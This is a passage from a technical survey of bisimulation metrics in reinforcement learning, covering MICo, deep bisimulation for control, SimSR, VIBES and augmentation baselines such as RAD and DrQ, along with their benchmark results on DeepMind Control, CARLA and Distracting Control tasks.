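*Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012), by the same three authors, extends the definition to continuous state spaces, so the metric also exists for images, but it is hard to compute. The standard algorithm stores a distance for every pair of states and updates them all in every round. With $n$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, each round requires $n^2|\mathcal{A}|$ Wasserstein distances, each of which takes about $n^3$ operations in practice, according to *MICo* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021). The robot with 1,000 distinguishable states in front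 of a 500-frame video has 500,000 hidden states, so each round takes about $3 \times 10^{28}$ operations per action. Leaving out the video would reduce this to about $10^{15}$, but that requires already knowing that the video is irrelevant, which computing the metric was supposed to establish.

An agent also doesn't know the transition probabilities. It may see a given image only once, which gives it a single sample of what follows, for a single action. Estimates of the Wasserstein distance from such samples are too large on average. For example, two copies of the mid-step state with $p=0.5$ have the same next-state distribution, so the true Wasserstein distance between their distributions is 0. But if we draw one next state from each copy, half the time one robot is standing and the other has fallen, and their distance is 1, so the estimate is 0.5 on average.

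The maximum over actions is another obstacle, because a robot with continuous joint torques has infinitely many actions and the agent has tried almost none of them from any given image.

### The on-policy metric

Castro removed the maximum by comparing states only under the policy $\pi$ that the agent follows:

$$d^\pi(i,j) = (1-c)\,\big|R^\pi(i)-R^\pi(j)\big| + c\,W_1\big(P^\pi(\cdot \mid i),\,P^\pi(\cdot \mid j);\,d^\pi\big).$$

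Here $R^\pi$ and $P^\pi$ are the reward and the next-state distribution averaged over the policy's actions. With $c=\gamma$, the distance bounds differences in $V^\pi$, just as the full metric bounds differences in $V^*$. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) presents deep bisimulation for control, which trains an encoder to approximate this distance.

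The on-policy metric contains no information about actions that the policy does not take, and it changes whenever the policy changes. It can also merge states that need different actions. Suppose the policy always walks to the marker, and two images show the marker equally far away, one to the left and one to the right. The robot collects the same rewards in both cases, so $d^\pi=0$. An encoder that matched this distance exactly would give both images the same representation, and a policy using that representation could not choose the correct direction for both. The full metric distinguishes the images because it also compares the results of walking left from each.

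The definition still contains a Wasserstein distance, which Castro's algorithms avoid computing by assuming deterministic transitions. Each distribution is then a single next state, so the Wasserstein distance is $d$ between the two next states. One algorithm keeps a table of distances, initially all zero, and samples pairs of transitions. For the full metric, it raises a stored distance whenever a sampled pair implies a larger one. The table converges to the exact metric if the algorithm keeps sampling every possible pair. Another algorithm trains a neural network to approximate the distances, which makes continuous states possible. The assumption of deterministic transitions allows for a video that plays in a fixed order but not for a wall that changes colour at random.

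### MICo, a distance that samples can estimate

Castro and colleagues took the opposite approach to the sampling problem. They made the quantity that single samples estimate into the definition. Their distance is called MICo, for matching under independent couplings:

$$U^\pi(i,j) = (1-c)\,\big|R^\pi(i)-R^\pi(j)\big| + c\,\mathbb{E}\big[U^\pi(i',j')\big],$$

where $i'$ and $j'$ are next states drawn independently under the policy. (They weight the two terms by 1 and $\gamma$, which only changes the scale.) The Wasserstein distance looks for the cheapest way to pair up the next states, whereas MICo pairs them at random.

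This equation is the value function equation for an MDP in which each state is a pair of original states and the reward is the difference between their rewards. MICo is therefore the value of a pair, and standard methods for learning values from samples apply. Castro and colleagues prove that one such method converges to the exact distance if it updates every pair infinitely often with suitable step sizes and the reward depends only on the state. If the reward also depends on the action and the policy is random, sampled reward differences overestimate the difference in average reward. MICo keeps the bound on $V^\pi$, and with known probabilities each round takes about $n^4$ operations, compared with $n^5|\mathcal{A}|$ for the full metric.

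The drawback is that a state can have a positive distance from itself, which grows with the spread of its possible futures. For the mid-step state with $p=0.5$, two independent draws differ half the time, so its self-distance is $U^\pi = 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.25$. Its distance from the fallen state is also 0.25.

Subtracting half of each state's self-distance gives a reduced distance that is always 0 between a state and itself, but the value bound no longer holds. The reduced distance from mid-step to fallen is 0.125, which would allow a difference in value of at most 0.25, but the true difference is 0.5. Castro and colleagues use a two-state example to prove that the bound can fail. To see how much this matters, they generated random MDPs and 100 random policies for each. On average, the reduced distance still exceeded the difference in values, and by a smaller margin than MICo or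 the on-policy metric did, though individual violations are possible. In a grid world with four rooms, features built from the reduced distance predicted state values about as well as features built from the on-policy metric.

### Which distances ignore exogenous noise

In an exogenous block MDP, an ideal distance would be 0 between any two images that show the same task-relevant state $s$ with different noise $\xi$. Luo and colleagues prove that the full metric always has this property, by induction on the rounds of the recursion, starting from $d=0$. The two images give equal rewards under every action, because the reward depends only on $s$ and the action. The next task-relevant state also has the same distribution for both, so the next images can be paired so that each pair shares the same $s'$. Every such pair has distance 0 from the previous round, so the transport term is 0 and the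 distance between the original two images stays at 0.

The argument does not use the assumption that the noise evolves independently of $s$, so it also applies to the lamp, which affects neither the reward nor the robot's movements. The exact metric would ignore the lamp even in a single corridor, where invariant causal prediction returns nothing. To estimate the metric well enough to benefit from this, an agent would still need images in which the lamp's brightness and the robot's position vary separately.

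For the on-policy metric, the same proof works only if the policy ignores the noise. Otherwise the two images can lead to different actions and different rewards. Luo and colleagues show that this can happen even with an optimal policy when two actions are equally good. Suppose the robot can take a reward of 0.5 now or a reward of 1 one step later, with no reward afterwards in either case. With $\gamma=0.5$, both choices have a value of 0.5, so an optimal policy may take the first when the wall is red and the second when it is blue. With $c=0.5$, the on-policy distance between the two images is then 0.5, half the maximum, although their values are equal and the images differ only in the wall's color.

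Early in training, before the encoder has learned to filter out the background, the policy is likely to react to it. The on-policy metric then separates images by background, so training the encoder to match the metric favors keeping background information. Later training can break this feedback loop only if something other than the metric makes the policy stop using the background.

Another problem with MICo is that two images of the mid-step robot are 0.25 apart even if the policy ignores the wall. Luo and colleagues state that MICo generally gives such pairs a nonzero distance unless both the policy and the transitions are deterministic. When the policy ignores the noise, both terms of MICo depend only on the task-relevant states, so an image is exactly as far from itself as from an image of the same posture in front of another wall. The wall therefore doesn't cause the distance in this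 example, and the reduced distance between the two images is 0. The reduced distance ignores exogenous noise under the same condition as the on-policy metric, but it doesn't provide a bound on values.

The five metric-learning methods Luo and colleagues compare all build on the on-policy metric or MICo, because the full metric is too hard to approximate. None of them has the full metric's unconditional guarantee. They also use rewards from stored experience that earlier policies collected, so the on-policy distance they estimate is not quite the current policy's.

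## Deep networks trained to match a bisimulation metric

Deep bisimulation for control (DBC) trains an encoder so that the L1 distance between the representations of two images (the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates) matches the on-policy bisimulation distance between the images. This avoids storing a distance for every pair of images. Two images of the same posture in front of different walls should then get the same vector, and a policy that takes only that vector as input cannot react to the wall.

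### How DBC trains the encoder

DBC repeats the following steps throughout training:

1. The agent encodes the current image, acts, and stores the transition.
2. It draws a batch of stored transitions and pairs each transition $i$ with a random partner $j$ by shuffling a copy of the batch.
3. SAC updates the actor and critic. The critic's loss also adjusts the encoder.
4. The encoder takes a gradient step that brings the distance within each pair closer to a target.
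5. A dynamics model learns to predict the next representation, as a Gaussian distribution, from the present representation and the action.

The loss in step 4, with $z=\phi(x)$ and $\hat{P}$ for the dynamics model, is

$$J(\phi) = \Big( \|z_i - z_j\|_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat{P}(\cdot \mid \bar{z}_i,a_i),\, \hat{P}(\cdot \mid \bar{z}_j,a_j)\big) \Big)^2.$$

The bars mean that the gradient does not pass through the target, so the encoder can reduce the loss only by moving $z_i$ and $z_j$. $W_2$ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance that squares the distances moved. For two Gaussians with means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ it has a closed form,

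$$W_2^2 = \|\mu_i - \mu_j\|_2^2 + \big\|\Sigma_i^{1/2} - \Sigma_j^{1/2}\big\|_F^2,$$

where the last term is the sum of squared differences between matrix entries. This formula removes the expensive transport problem that made the exact metric impractical.

For example, suppose one robot earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. Their predicted next representations have equal spread, and their means differ by 0.3 in one coordinate and 0.4 in another. Then $W_2=0.5$, and with $\gamma=0.99$ the target distance is $1+0.495=1.495$. If the two current representations are 1.2 apart, the gradient step moves them further apart.

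*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) lists three ways DBC departs from the metric's definition. DBC uses $W_2$ in place of $W_1$, it measures L1 distance between representations but Euclidean distance inside $W_2$, and it relies on a learned dynamics model. The existing proofs that a unique metric exists do not cover this combination.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues extend Ferns and colleagues' bound for merging nearby states by adding the encoder's largest distance error to the cluster radius. The bound is as loose as before when $\gamma$ is close to 1, so the evidence for DBC comes from experiments.

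### Control with moving backgrounds

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues tested DBC on nine DeepMind Control tasks with ten random seeds each. They compared it with four alternatives:

- SLAC learns a latent dynamics model by reconstructing images.
- DeepMDP trains its encoder to predict the reward and its own next output.
- A reconstruction baseline keeps DBC's architecture but replaces the metric loss with image reconstruction.
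- A contrastive baseline, also with DBC's architecture, learns to pick out the true future observation from among others.

With the standard plain backgrounds, SLAC generally performed best. When coloured circles drifted behind the robot like molecules of an ideal gas, DBC performed about as well as before, while the other methods' returns began to fall. With natural videos in the background, DBC did substantially better than all the alternatives. The results are shown as learning curves without a table of final scores, so they support the ranking of the methods better than the size of any gap between them.

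The pattern fits the theory. On a plain background, almost everything that changes is relevant, so reconstructing the whole image does little harm and gives the encoder a rich training signal. When a video plays in the background, most of what the network has to reconstruct is irrelevant.

These curves mainly measure how well an agent learns in the presence of distractors. In a separate test of zero-shot generalization, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues trained DBC with the drifting circles, evaluated it on natural videos, and compared it with DBC trained on the videos. They conclude that the encoder had learned to ignore the background whatever it contained. They also reused an encoder on the same robot with new reward functions. DBC also learned faster than an agent built on Castro's neural network for distances, which puts an extra network on top of the encoder.

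### Highway driving

The second test used CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic images. The car shared a figure-eight highway with 20 other vehicles and had to travel as far as possible in 1,000 time steps, or 50 simulated seconds. Five roof cameras gave it a 300-degree view. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues left out SLAC, which had been easily distracted by videos, and added plain SAC trained directly from images. The table gives averages over 100 episodes after 100,000 training steps, and the learning curves come from three seeds.

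| Measure | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes (100 m) | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Average distance | 123.2 m | 106.7 m | 179.0 m |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |
| Average steering | 16.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Average braking | 1.3% | 4.3% | 1.6% |

DBC drove about 45% further than SAC on average and reached 100 metres twice as often. Most of its episodes still failed early, and a minority of long drives raised its average. If 76% of episodes ended before 100 metres, they contributed at most 76 metres to the average, so the remaining episodes must have averaged more than 400 metres.

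DeepMDP's crashes were about 27% less intense than DBC's. The reward function may explain why DBC did not do better. It gives 1 per metre of progress and subtracts only 0.0001 per newton-second of collision impulse, so an impulse of 2,673 newton-seconds reduces the reward by only as much as 27 centimetres of progress adds. A representation organized around this reward may therefore barely distinguish a hard crash from a gentle one, except by the progress lost afterwards.

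### Exploding and collapsing representations

DBC's encoder helps to produce its own training targets, and Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong found that this can go wrong in two ways.

Representations can explode. With exact dynamics, no bisimulation distance can exceed

$$\frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 100 for rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$. A learned dynamics model need not respect this limit. Suppose it places next representations 5% further apart than they should be. Each round of the recursion then multiplies distances by $0.99 \times 1.05$, or about 1.04, and they grow without limit. On a version of cart-pole with sparse rewards, DBC's representations did explode. The remedy is to project every representation and every prediction back into a ball whose diameter equals the theoretical maximum.

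Representations can also collapse to a single point. Suppose the robot in the corridor has never reached the marker and every stored reward is 0. An encoder that gives all images the same vector then matches every target exactly. The policy can't use that vector to steer the robot to the marker, so the rewards stay at 0 and nothing corrects the encoder.

For deterministic transitions, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that the average on-policy distance between two states the policy visits is the average difference in their rewards divided by $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the average distance is 50 if the policy earns a reward of 1 in half the states it visits and 0 in the rest, but only about 2 if it earns that reward in 1% of them. The full metric is less vulnerable to this shrinkage when rewards are rare, because it also accounts for actions that would lead to the marker.

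Zhang, McAllister and colleagues proved that their metric converges to the metric of an optimal policy, provided that the policy keeps improving. This assumption can fail when the representation collapses, because the policy improves only if the encoder preserves enough information. The theorem was supposed to help establish that the encoder does so.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also add an intrinsic reward and an inverse dynamics loss to help prevent collapse. The intrinsic reward rewards the agent for transitions that its dynamics model predicts badly, which encourages exploration and makes rewards differ between states. It changes the metric's target during training, but should fade as the model improves. The inverse dynamics loss trains the encoder so that the action taken between two successive states can be predicted from their representations. This preserves information about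 what the agent controls without requiring the encoder to store the background.

They tested the changes on cart-pole with the rewarded range of pole angles cut to 1% of its usual width. DBC performed poorly, while plain SAC solved the task. This makes sense because uninformative rewards give SAC little to learn from but do not push it to merge images. When they added random noise variables to the observation, SAC failed too, but the constrained encoder with intrinsic rewards still succeeded. In a noisy version of Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, every method without intrinsic rewards stayed near zero. DBC needed both intrinsic rewards and the norm constraint.

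The larger tests used images from two DeepMind Control tasks, with five seeds. The improved method clearly beat DBC on both, with and without video backgrounds. Its advantage over SAC was much smaller. It performed slightly below SAC on the plain version of Cheetah Run and learned only somewhat faster than SAC with video backgrounds. Some of DBC's early advantage over other representation losses may therefore be weaker evidence of an advantage over using no such loss.

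The representations still sometimes all had norms close to the maximum allowed, which suggests that the constraint kept the norms from exploding without removing the cause.

### SimSR, RAP and policy similarity

Several methods keep the recursion but change what it compares. Zang, Li and Wang (2021), in *SimSR*, scale every representation to length 1 and use the cosine distance

$$d(x,y) = 1 - \frac{\phi(x)^\top \phi(y)}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(y)\|}.$$

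SimSR uses cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, so their lengths cannot grow without bound. It also uses the same distance on both sides of the recursion, which removes the mismatch between distances in DBC. The target for a pair of states is the reward difference plus $\gamma$ times the cosine distance between two sampled next representations. These representations come from an ensemble of Gaussian dynamics models or, in a simpler version, from encoding the next images the agent saw.

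The cosine distance between a vector and itself is always 0. Zang, Li and Wang think this protects against the collapse they expect from MICo, in which a state's distance from itself can be above 0. But they also state that SimSR's update has the same fixed point as MICo's, which conflicts with a self-distance of 0 when outcomes are random. For example, MICo gives the mid-step robot a distance of 0.25 from itself, while a cosine distance must give 0. In such cases, training can only reach a compromise between the targets.

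SimSR's experiments covered five DeepMind Control tasks with plain backgrounds and three with natural videos, again using five seeds and reporting results only as learning curves. The baselines included DBC, MICo, DeepMDP and CURL, a contrastive method that trains the encoder to match different crops of the same image. On plain backgrounds, SimSR led by a wide margin on three tasks and was competitive on the other two. It also led on the video tasks, where CURL did better than the older bisimulation methods. SimSR did not reach acceptable performance without scaling to unit length.

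RAP, short for "reducing approximation gap", changes how the recursion compares future states. *Approximated Behavioral Metric-based State Projection for Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses what appears to be the same distance under the abbreviation RAG. This distance adds the difference between two states' expected rewards to the distance between the average next states predicted by a dynamics model. Comparing averages avoids both the Wasserstein distance and the error from pairing random outcomes, but it discards any difference in spread. A state that leads to either of two extremes could look the same as one that always leads to the midpoint. This version uses MICo's form for the distance between representations.

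Policy similarity embeddings do not compare rewards. *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy similarity metric that treats two states as close when the agent should behave similarly in them. A contrastive loss then pulls together the representations of states that are close under this metric.

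Policy similarity separates the two images with the marker equally far to the left and to the right, because the robot has to walk in a different direction in each. The on-policy bisimulation metric merges them. Policy similarity also groups two corridors that need the same actions, even if one gives twice the reward. However, a small distance between two states no longer limits how much their values can differ, and the comparison depends on the quality of the policy that supplies the actions.

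### Learning from a fixed dataset

In all the experiments so far, the agent collected new data while it learned. In offline reinforcement learning, it has only a fixed set of recorded transitions. Earlier studies had found that bisimulation methods did much worse than other representation losses in this setting, even though the policy behind the recordings never changes and the on-policy metric therefore has a stationary target. Zang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trace much of the problem to missing transitions.

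The training loss measures whether the distances agree with the recursion, but the goal is for them to agree with the true metric. A loss of zero implies correct distances if the agent checks every pair of states that the policy visits, but not if some of those pairs are missing from the data.

Suppose the dataset contains one transition from $i$ to $i'$ and one from $j$ to $j'$, both with a reward of 0, and nothing that starts in $i'$ or $j'$. Suppose also that no rewards follow, so that the true distance between $i$ and $j$ is 0. An encoder can set

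$$d(i,j)=C \quad \text{and} \quad d(i',j')=C/\gamma$$

for any $C$. The recursion then holds exactly, because $0 + \gamma \cdot C/\gamma = C$, and the loss is 0 although the distance between $i$ and $j$ is wrong by $C$. An agent that could still act might visit $i'$ and $j'$ and discover the mistake.

Zang, Li and colleagues replace the usual squared error with an expectile loss, which weights errors in one direction more than errors in the other. They aim to learn from pairs within the dataset without overfitting to its gaps. The loss acts as a regularizer and can't supply the missing transitions.

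They also identify the scale of the rewards as a problem. A cosine distance cannot exceed 2, but the metric can reach 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$. Most targets could then be above 2, and the encoder would fail to distinguish moderately different states from extremely different ones. Their version of SimSR normalizes the reward difference so that the targets fit the range of the cosine distance. They report that the two changes improved both MICo and SimSR on D4RL and Visual D4RL, which are collections of recorded control data with state readings and images, respectively, as observations.

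### A different reward gap and an adjustable weight

In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticize two parts of the on-policy metric itself. The first is its reward gap, which compares average rewards. Suppose that in each of two states, the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and one action gives a reward of 0 while the other gives a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.5 in both states, so the gap is 0 even if the action that gives 1 differs between them.

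They take the absolute difference before averaging:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a_i,a_j}\big|R(i,a_i)-R(j,a_j)\big| \quad \text{in place of} \quad \Big|\mathbb{E}_{a_i}R(i,a_i) - \mathbb{E}_{a_j}R(j,a_j)\Big|.$$

In the example, the new gap is 0.5 because two independently chosen actions give different rewards half the time. But the same calculation also gives a gap of 0.5 between either state and itself, so a larger distance is not necessarily more informative.

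The change makes more sense for state-action pairs, which the practical algorithm uses. A second encoder combines each state's representation with an action, and the loss compares the resulting vectors. If rewards are deterministic, a single sampled reward difference no longer overestimates the true difference once the actions are fixed. As with MICo, the definition now matches what the samples estimate.

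The second criticism concerns the fixed balance between present and future. Zhang, Wang and colleagues use the target

$$(1-c)\,|r_i-r_j| + c\,U\big(\phi(x_i'),\phi(x_j')\big),$$

where $U$ is the distance between next states, and let gradient descent adjust $c$ to reduce the loss. With MICo's distance, $c$ rose from its starting value of 0.5 on all nine control tasks. With SimSR's distance it fell on some of them. Their bound on value differences uses the agent's discount factor, and a $c$ below $\gamma$ loses that guarantee. A weight that makes the targets easy to match need not be the one that preserves the most useful information.

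They added each version to DrQ-v2, an agent that randomly shifts its training images, and ran three seeds on nine DeepMind Control tasks with plain backgrounds. The next table shows the published scores averaged over the nine tasks. The baselines' scores come from an earlier paper that used six seeds.

| Method | Average score | Tasks on which it beat DrQ-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | 401 | n/a |
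| MICo | 298 | 2 of 9 |
| SimSR | 311 | 2 of 9 |
| Revised MICo | 527 | 8 of 9 |
| Revised SimSR | 513 | 9 of 9 |
| TACO | 560 | 9 of 9 |

Adding the original metrics made DrQ-v2 worse on most tasks, even though these methods had beaten their rivals in earlier papers. The revised versions raised DrQ-v2's average score by about 30%, but TACO, which predicts future representations from sequences of actions, had a higher average still. The revised metrics also improved on the originals in three robot manipulation tasks. None of these tests included distractors, so they show faster learning on clean images but not whether the revised metrics filter out backgrounds better than the originals.

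### Learning the relation without a distance

Every method above trains distances to match other distances. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the original equivalence relation. Its method, VIBES, checks whether the representation contains enough information to predict the reward and the representation at the next step.

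VIBES replaces the model-learning part of Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment by reconstructing images and then trains its policy on imagined sequences. The encoder turns the history of images and actions into a latent vector $z_t$. A dynamics model predicts $z_t$ from only the previous latent vector and action, while an adversary network predicts it from the full history $h_{t-1}$. Training maximizes

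$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t\Big[\log \hat{p}(z_t \mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1}) - \log \hat{p}_{\text{adv}}(z_t \mid h_{t-1},a_{t-1}) + \log \hat{p}(r_t \mid z_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $h_{t-1}$ includes the earlier latent vectors.

Suppose the encoder keeps the pole's angle but drops its velocity. The adversary can recover the velocity from earlier images and predict the next angle better than the dynamics model. The difference lowers the objective, which pushes the encoder to keep the velocity. If the latent vector already contains everything in the history that helps predict the next latent vector, a perfect adversary has no advantage and the first two terms cancel on average.

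A constant latent vector would also make them cancel, so only the reward term forces the encoder to keep any information. VIBES should therefore still have difficulty when rewards are uninformative.

Freed and colleagues prove that if perfect prediction is possible, every optimal solution groups histories into a bisimulation relation. This does not guarantee that the encoder discards distractors, because the relation that never merges any histories is also a bisimulation, and an encoder that stored the entire background video could satisfy the objective. A bottleneck encourages the encoder to discard them. Each latent vector is sampled from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01 around a mean of length 1, which limits how much information it can carry. Their theory does not cover the effect of the bottleneck, and the bottleneck's noise rules out the perfect prediction that the proof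 assumes.

The main benchmark was the Distracting Control Suite, which plays videos behind the robot, changes its colour and moves the camera. The scores below are averages with 95% confidence intervals after 500,000 steps, measured with background videos not used in training. The VIBES scores come from five seeds, and the CoRe and CURL scores come from earlier work that used ten.

| Method | Average of six tasks | Reacher Easy | Walker Walk |
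|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 ± 29 | 930 ± 12 | 574 ± 56 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 ± 27 | 925 ± 21 | 556 ± 23 |
| HRSSM (bisimulation-based) | 599 ± 58 | 598 ± 63 | 611 ± 82 |
| CoRe (contrastive) | 586 ± 38 | 340 ± 118 | 744 ± 78 |
| VIBES architecture with reconstruction | 417 ± 49 | 360 ± 280 | 639 ± 101 |
| CURL | 391 ± 22 | 253 ± 78 | 678 ± 69 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 ± 10 | 332 ± 17 | 547 ± 7 |
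| DBC | 68 ± 12 | 89 ± 21 | 29 ± 2 |

VIBES beat the next-best method by about 100 points and had the highest score on four of the six tasks. Much of this lead came from Reacher Easy, where an arm must touch a randomly placed target. On the other five tasks, VIBES averaged 655 and CoRe averaged 635. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods emphasize what the agent's actions affect and so neglect the target, which the arm's movements don't affect but which determines the reward.

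DBC's score of 68 is far below what its original results would suggest. This benchmark is harder because the colour and camera also change, and the score comes from a competitor's experiment. Even so, it leaves little reason to consider DBC strong by current standards.

VIBES also learned faster than DreamerV3 and the reconstruction version in four runs with a simulated 100-link swimmer, where the input was 401 numerical readings instead of images. VIBES needed no image augmentation in any of these tests.

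VIBES compared less favourably with DreamerV3 on robot manipulation. In two tasks with photographs of real rooms as backgrounds, VIBES scored 562 for lifting a cube and 757 for turning a tap, while DreamerV3 scored 607 and 851. Neither difference was statistically significant with six seeds, and VIBES used about a third as many parameters. For the cube task, Freed and colleagues also looked up the nearest neighbours of each representation. In VIBES, 8% of these neighbours shared the same background room, compared with 41% in DreamerV3 and about 1% expected by chance. DreamerV3 kept much more of the background, but this did not measurably reduce its return when the room stayed still throughout each episode and its network was larger.

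## Augmentation and prediction baselines in pixel-based control

A bisimulation method has to learn from rewards and transitions which parts of an image don't matter. With image augmentation, the designer instead decides in advance that some change to the image is irrelevant and applies it at random throughout training. Another simple baseline trains the encoder to predict the reward and its own next output, without comparing pairs of states. Papers on bisimulation metrics often omit these baselines or use weak versions of them, and stronger versions remove much of the metrics' apparent advantage.

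### Stating an invariance by hand

RAD (Laskin et al., 2020) leaves the SAC algorithm unchanged and alters only the stored images. Its most successful augmentation is the random crop. The simulator renders a 100 by 100 pixel image, and the network receives an 84 by 84 pixel window cut from a random position.

DrQ, which Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus proposed in the same year, uses a random shift. It pads the image by four pixels on every side and cuts a window of the original size from the result, so the picture moves by up to four pixels in each direction. DrQ also averages the critic's training target over $K$ shifted copies of the next image:

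$$y = r + \gamma\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q\big(T_k(x'),a'_k\big).$$

Here $T_k$ is a random shift and $a'_k$ is an action the policy chooses for the shifted image. The critic then learns to output $y$ for several shifted copies of the current image. DrQ-v2 keeps the shift, drops the averaging and replaces SAC with an algorithm that learns a deterministic policy.

Small shifts don't prepare an agent for a new background. SVEA, a 2021 method by Hansen, Su and Wang, adds stronger changes, such as blending in an unrelated photograph or passing the image through a random filter that scrambles its colours. Strong changes make the critic's targets noisy, so SVEA computes the targets without them. It then trains the critic to predict the same target from both the ordinary image and the strongly altered one.

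All four methods rest on the same claim about the task:

$$Q^*(T(x),a) = Q^*(x,a) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Nothing in the training data tests this claim. In the corridor, shifting the picture by four pixels leaves the marker on the same side of the robot, so the claim is nearly true. Flipping the picture moves the marker from the robot's left to its right while the action "walk left" stays the same, so the claim is false and the critic learns to average two different values. Scrambling the colours is safe if they belong to a video on the wall, but not if the floor's colour shows whether it is wet. The designer needs no environment labels or informative rewards, but must judge correctly which changes to the picture don't matter for the task.

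### When cropping helps

Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Representations for Pixel-Based Control*, tested augmentation on six DeepMind Control tasks with videos of driving cars behind the robot, running each method five times. RAD did well with random crops, but with flips or rotations it did about as well as an unaugmented agent trained with two prediction losses. When both agents used crops, they performed about equally well, but when both used flips, the agent with prediction losses did better.

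Their explanation is that the robot always stands in the middle of the picture, so a crop can remove background but never the robot, whereas a flip or rotation keeps every distracting pixel. To test this, they moved the robot off-centre or zoomed the camera out. The table gives RAD's average normalized scores on Cheetah Run and Walker Walk after 500,000 steps.

| Augmentation | Standard view | Robot off-centre | Camera zoomed out |
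|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 0.34 ± 0.14 | 0.30 ± 0.08 | 0.23 ± 0.10 |
| Flip | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.07 | 0.23 ± 0.07 |

Tomar and colleagues call the fall in the crop's performance drastic, but the error ranges overlap throughout. Zooming out also makes the robot smaller, which should make the task harder for any method, and the score with flips fell too.

Another problem with this explanation is that cropping may remove too little background. An 84 by 84 pixel window keeps 71% of a 100 by 100 image. Luo and colleagues found that background makes up 92.6% of the image in the walker task. If the framing was similar here and the crop removed only background, the background's share would fall to about 89.5%, so most of the image could still contain distractors. It seems at least as likely that crops help because they move the robot around the frame, which stops the network from fitting exact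 pixel positions. DrQ's shift removes only a few pixels at the edges, so any benefit it brings probably comes from moving the robot.

Augmentation can also lower an agent's scores. Tomar and colleagues added DrQ's shifts and brightness changes to DER, an agent tuned to learn Atari games from little data. Its score fell in 18 of 25 games, including from 6,857 to 339 in Hero and from 867 to 325 in Frostbite. It rose in the other seven, including from −19.3 to 6.4 in Pong. DrQ uses the same augmentation successfully with a different base agent. Tomar and colleagues attribute the losses to the part of DER that predicts a distribution of returns instead of an average, although they did not test that part separately.

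### DeepMDP's two losses

DeepMDP, which Gelada and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds two losses to the agent's usual ones. With $\hat{R}$ for a learned reward model and $\hat{P}$ for a learned model of the next representation, Luo and colleagues write them as

$$J_{\text{RP}} = \big(\hat{R}(\phi(x),a) - r\big)^2, \qquad J_{\text{ZP}} = -\log \hat{P}\big(\bar{\phi}(x') \mid \phi(x),a\big).$$

The first is the reward-prediction loss and the second is the self-prediction loss. As in DBC's loss, the bar blocks the gradient.

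These losses correspond to the two conditions in the definition of bisimulation, one on rewards and one on transitions. DBC also specifies how far apart two representations should be.

As with VIBES, these losses don't force the encoder to discard distractors. Luo and colleagues suggest that a narrow representation may filter them out, because an encoder with few output dimensions can keep only some of the information in its input.

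The kind of noise should also matter. If the wall changes colour at random at every step, its current colour doesn't help predict anything, so self-prediction doesn't train the encoder to store it. But a video frame does help predict the next frame, so once the encoder stores part of the video, self-prediction can train it to keep doing so.

### A baseline with only these losses

Tomar and colleagues built their baseline from SAC and the same two ideas. Their version predicts the reward from the predicted next representation:

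$$\big\|\phi(x') - \hat{P}(\phi(x),a)\big\|^2 + \big(r - \hat{R}(\hat{P}(\phi(x),a))\big)^2.$$

The two terms have equal weight, so there is no balance to tune. The baseline uses no metric, augmentation, contrastive loss or image reconstruction.

Removing reward prediction reduced performance the most. The transition loss is zero if every image has the same representation, and without the reward term the encoder collapsed towards that solution. The critic also carries reward information, but its value estimates are poor early in training, and distractors make them noisier. Removing transition prediction reduced performance slightly on most tasks and more on cart-pole.

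Performance fell when a linear layer replaced the small network that predicted rewards. Tomar and colleagues suggest that a linear layer pushes the encoder to keep only what the immediate reward depends on, which is the same problem as the missing velocities in cart-pole.

The baseline outperformed DBC on average across the six tasks. Since DBC is roughly this baseline plus a metric loss, Tomar and colleagues conclude that the agent does better without the metric. However, they took DBC's scores from its paper instead of running it themselves. DBC also has a probabilistic transition model, while the baseline's is deterministic, and the two sets of experiments used different code. The comparison shows that a simple agent can match DBC's published results, but not that the metric accounts for the difference.

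Other additions didn't improve on the baseline either. A contrastive version of the transition loss did worse, and a cosine loss from SPR, a strong Atari method, made little difference. Dreamer, which reconstructs whole images, did well on plain backgrounds. With video backgrounds, it failed on some tasks and scored below the baseline on most.

All six tasks give frequent rewards. When rewards are rare, reward prediction provides little training signal, and the baseline can collapse for the same reason as DBC. When a robot had to catch a ball in a cup, reconstructing only the relevant objects on a black background gave robust performance. This requires someone to specify which pixels are relevant, much as augmentation does.

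### A comparison in shared code

Luo and colleagues removed the main weakness of the earlier comparison by running every method in one code base. They compared SAC, DeepMDP and five metric-learning methods, all built on SAC, in 370 combinations of task and noise:

- 20 tasks with state readings, each with ten levels of added Gaussian noise (200 combinations).
- 14 tasks with images and six kinds of background, with the same kind of noise in training and testing (84).
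- The same 14 tasks with unseen images or videos at test time (56).
- Six of the state-reading tasks, in which a random matrix mixed the readings with five levels of noise (30).

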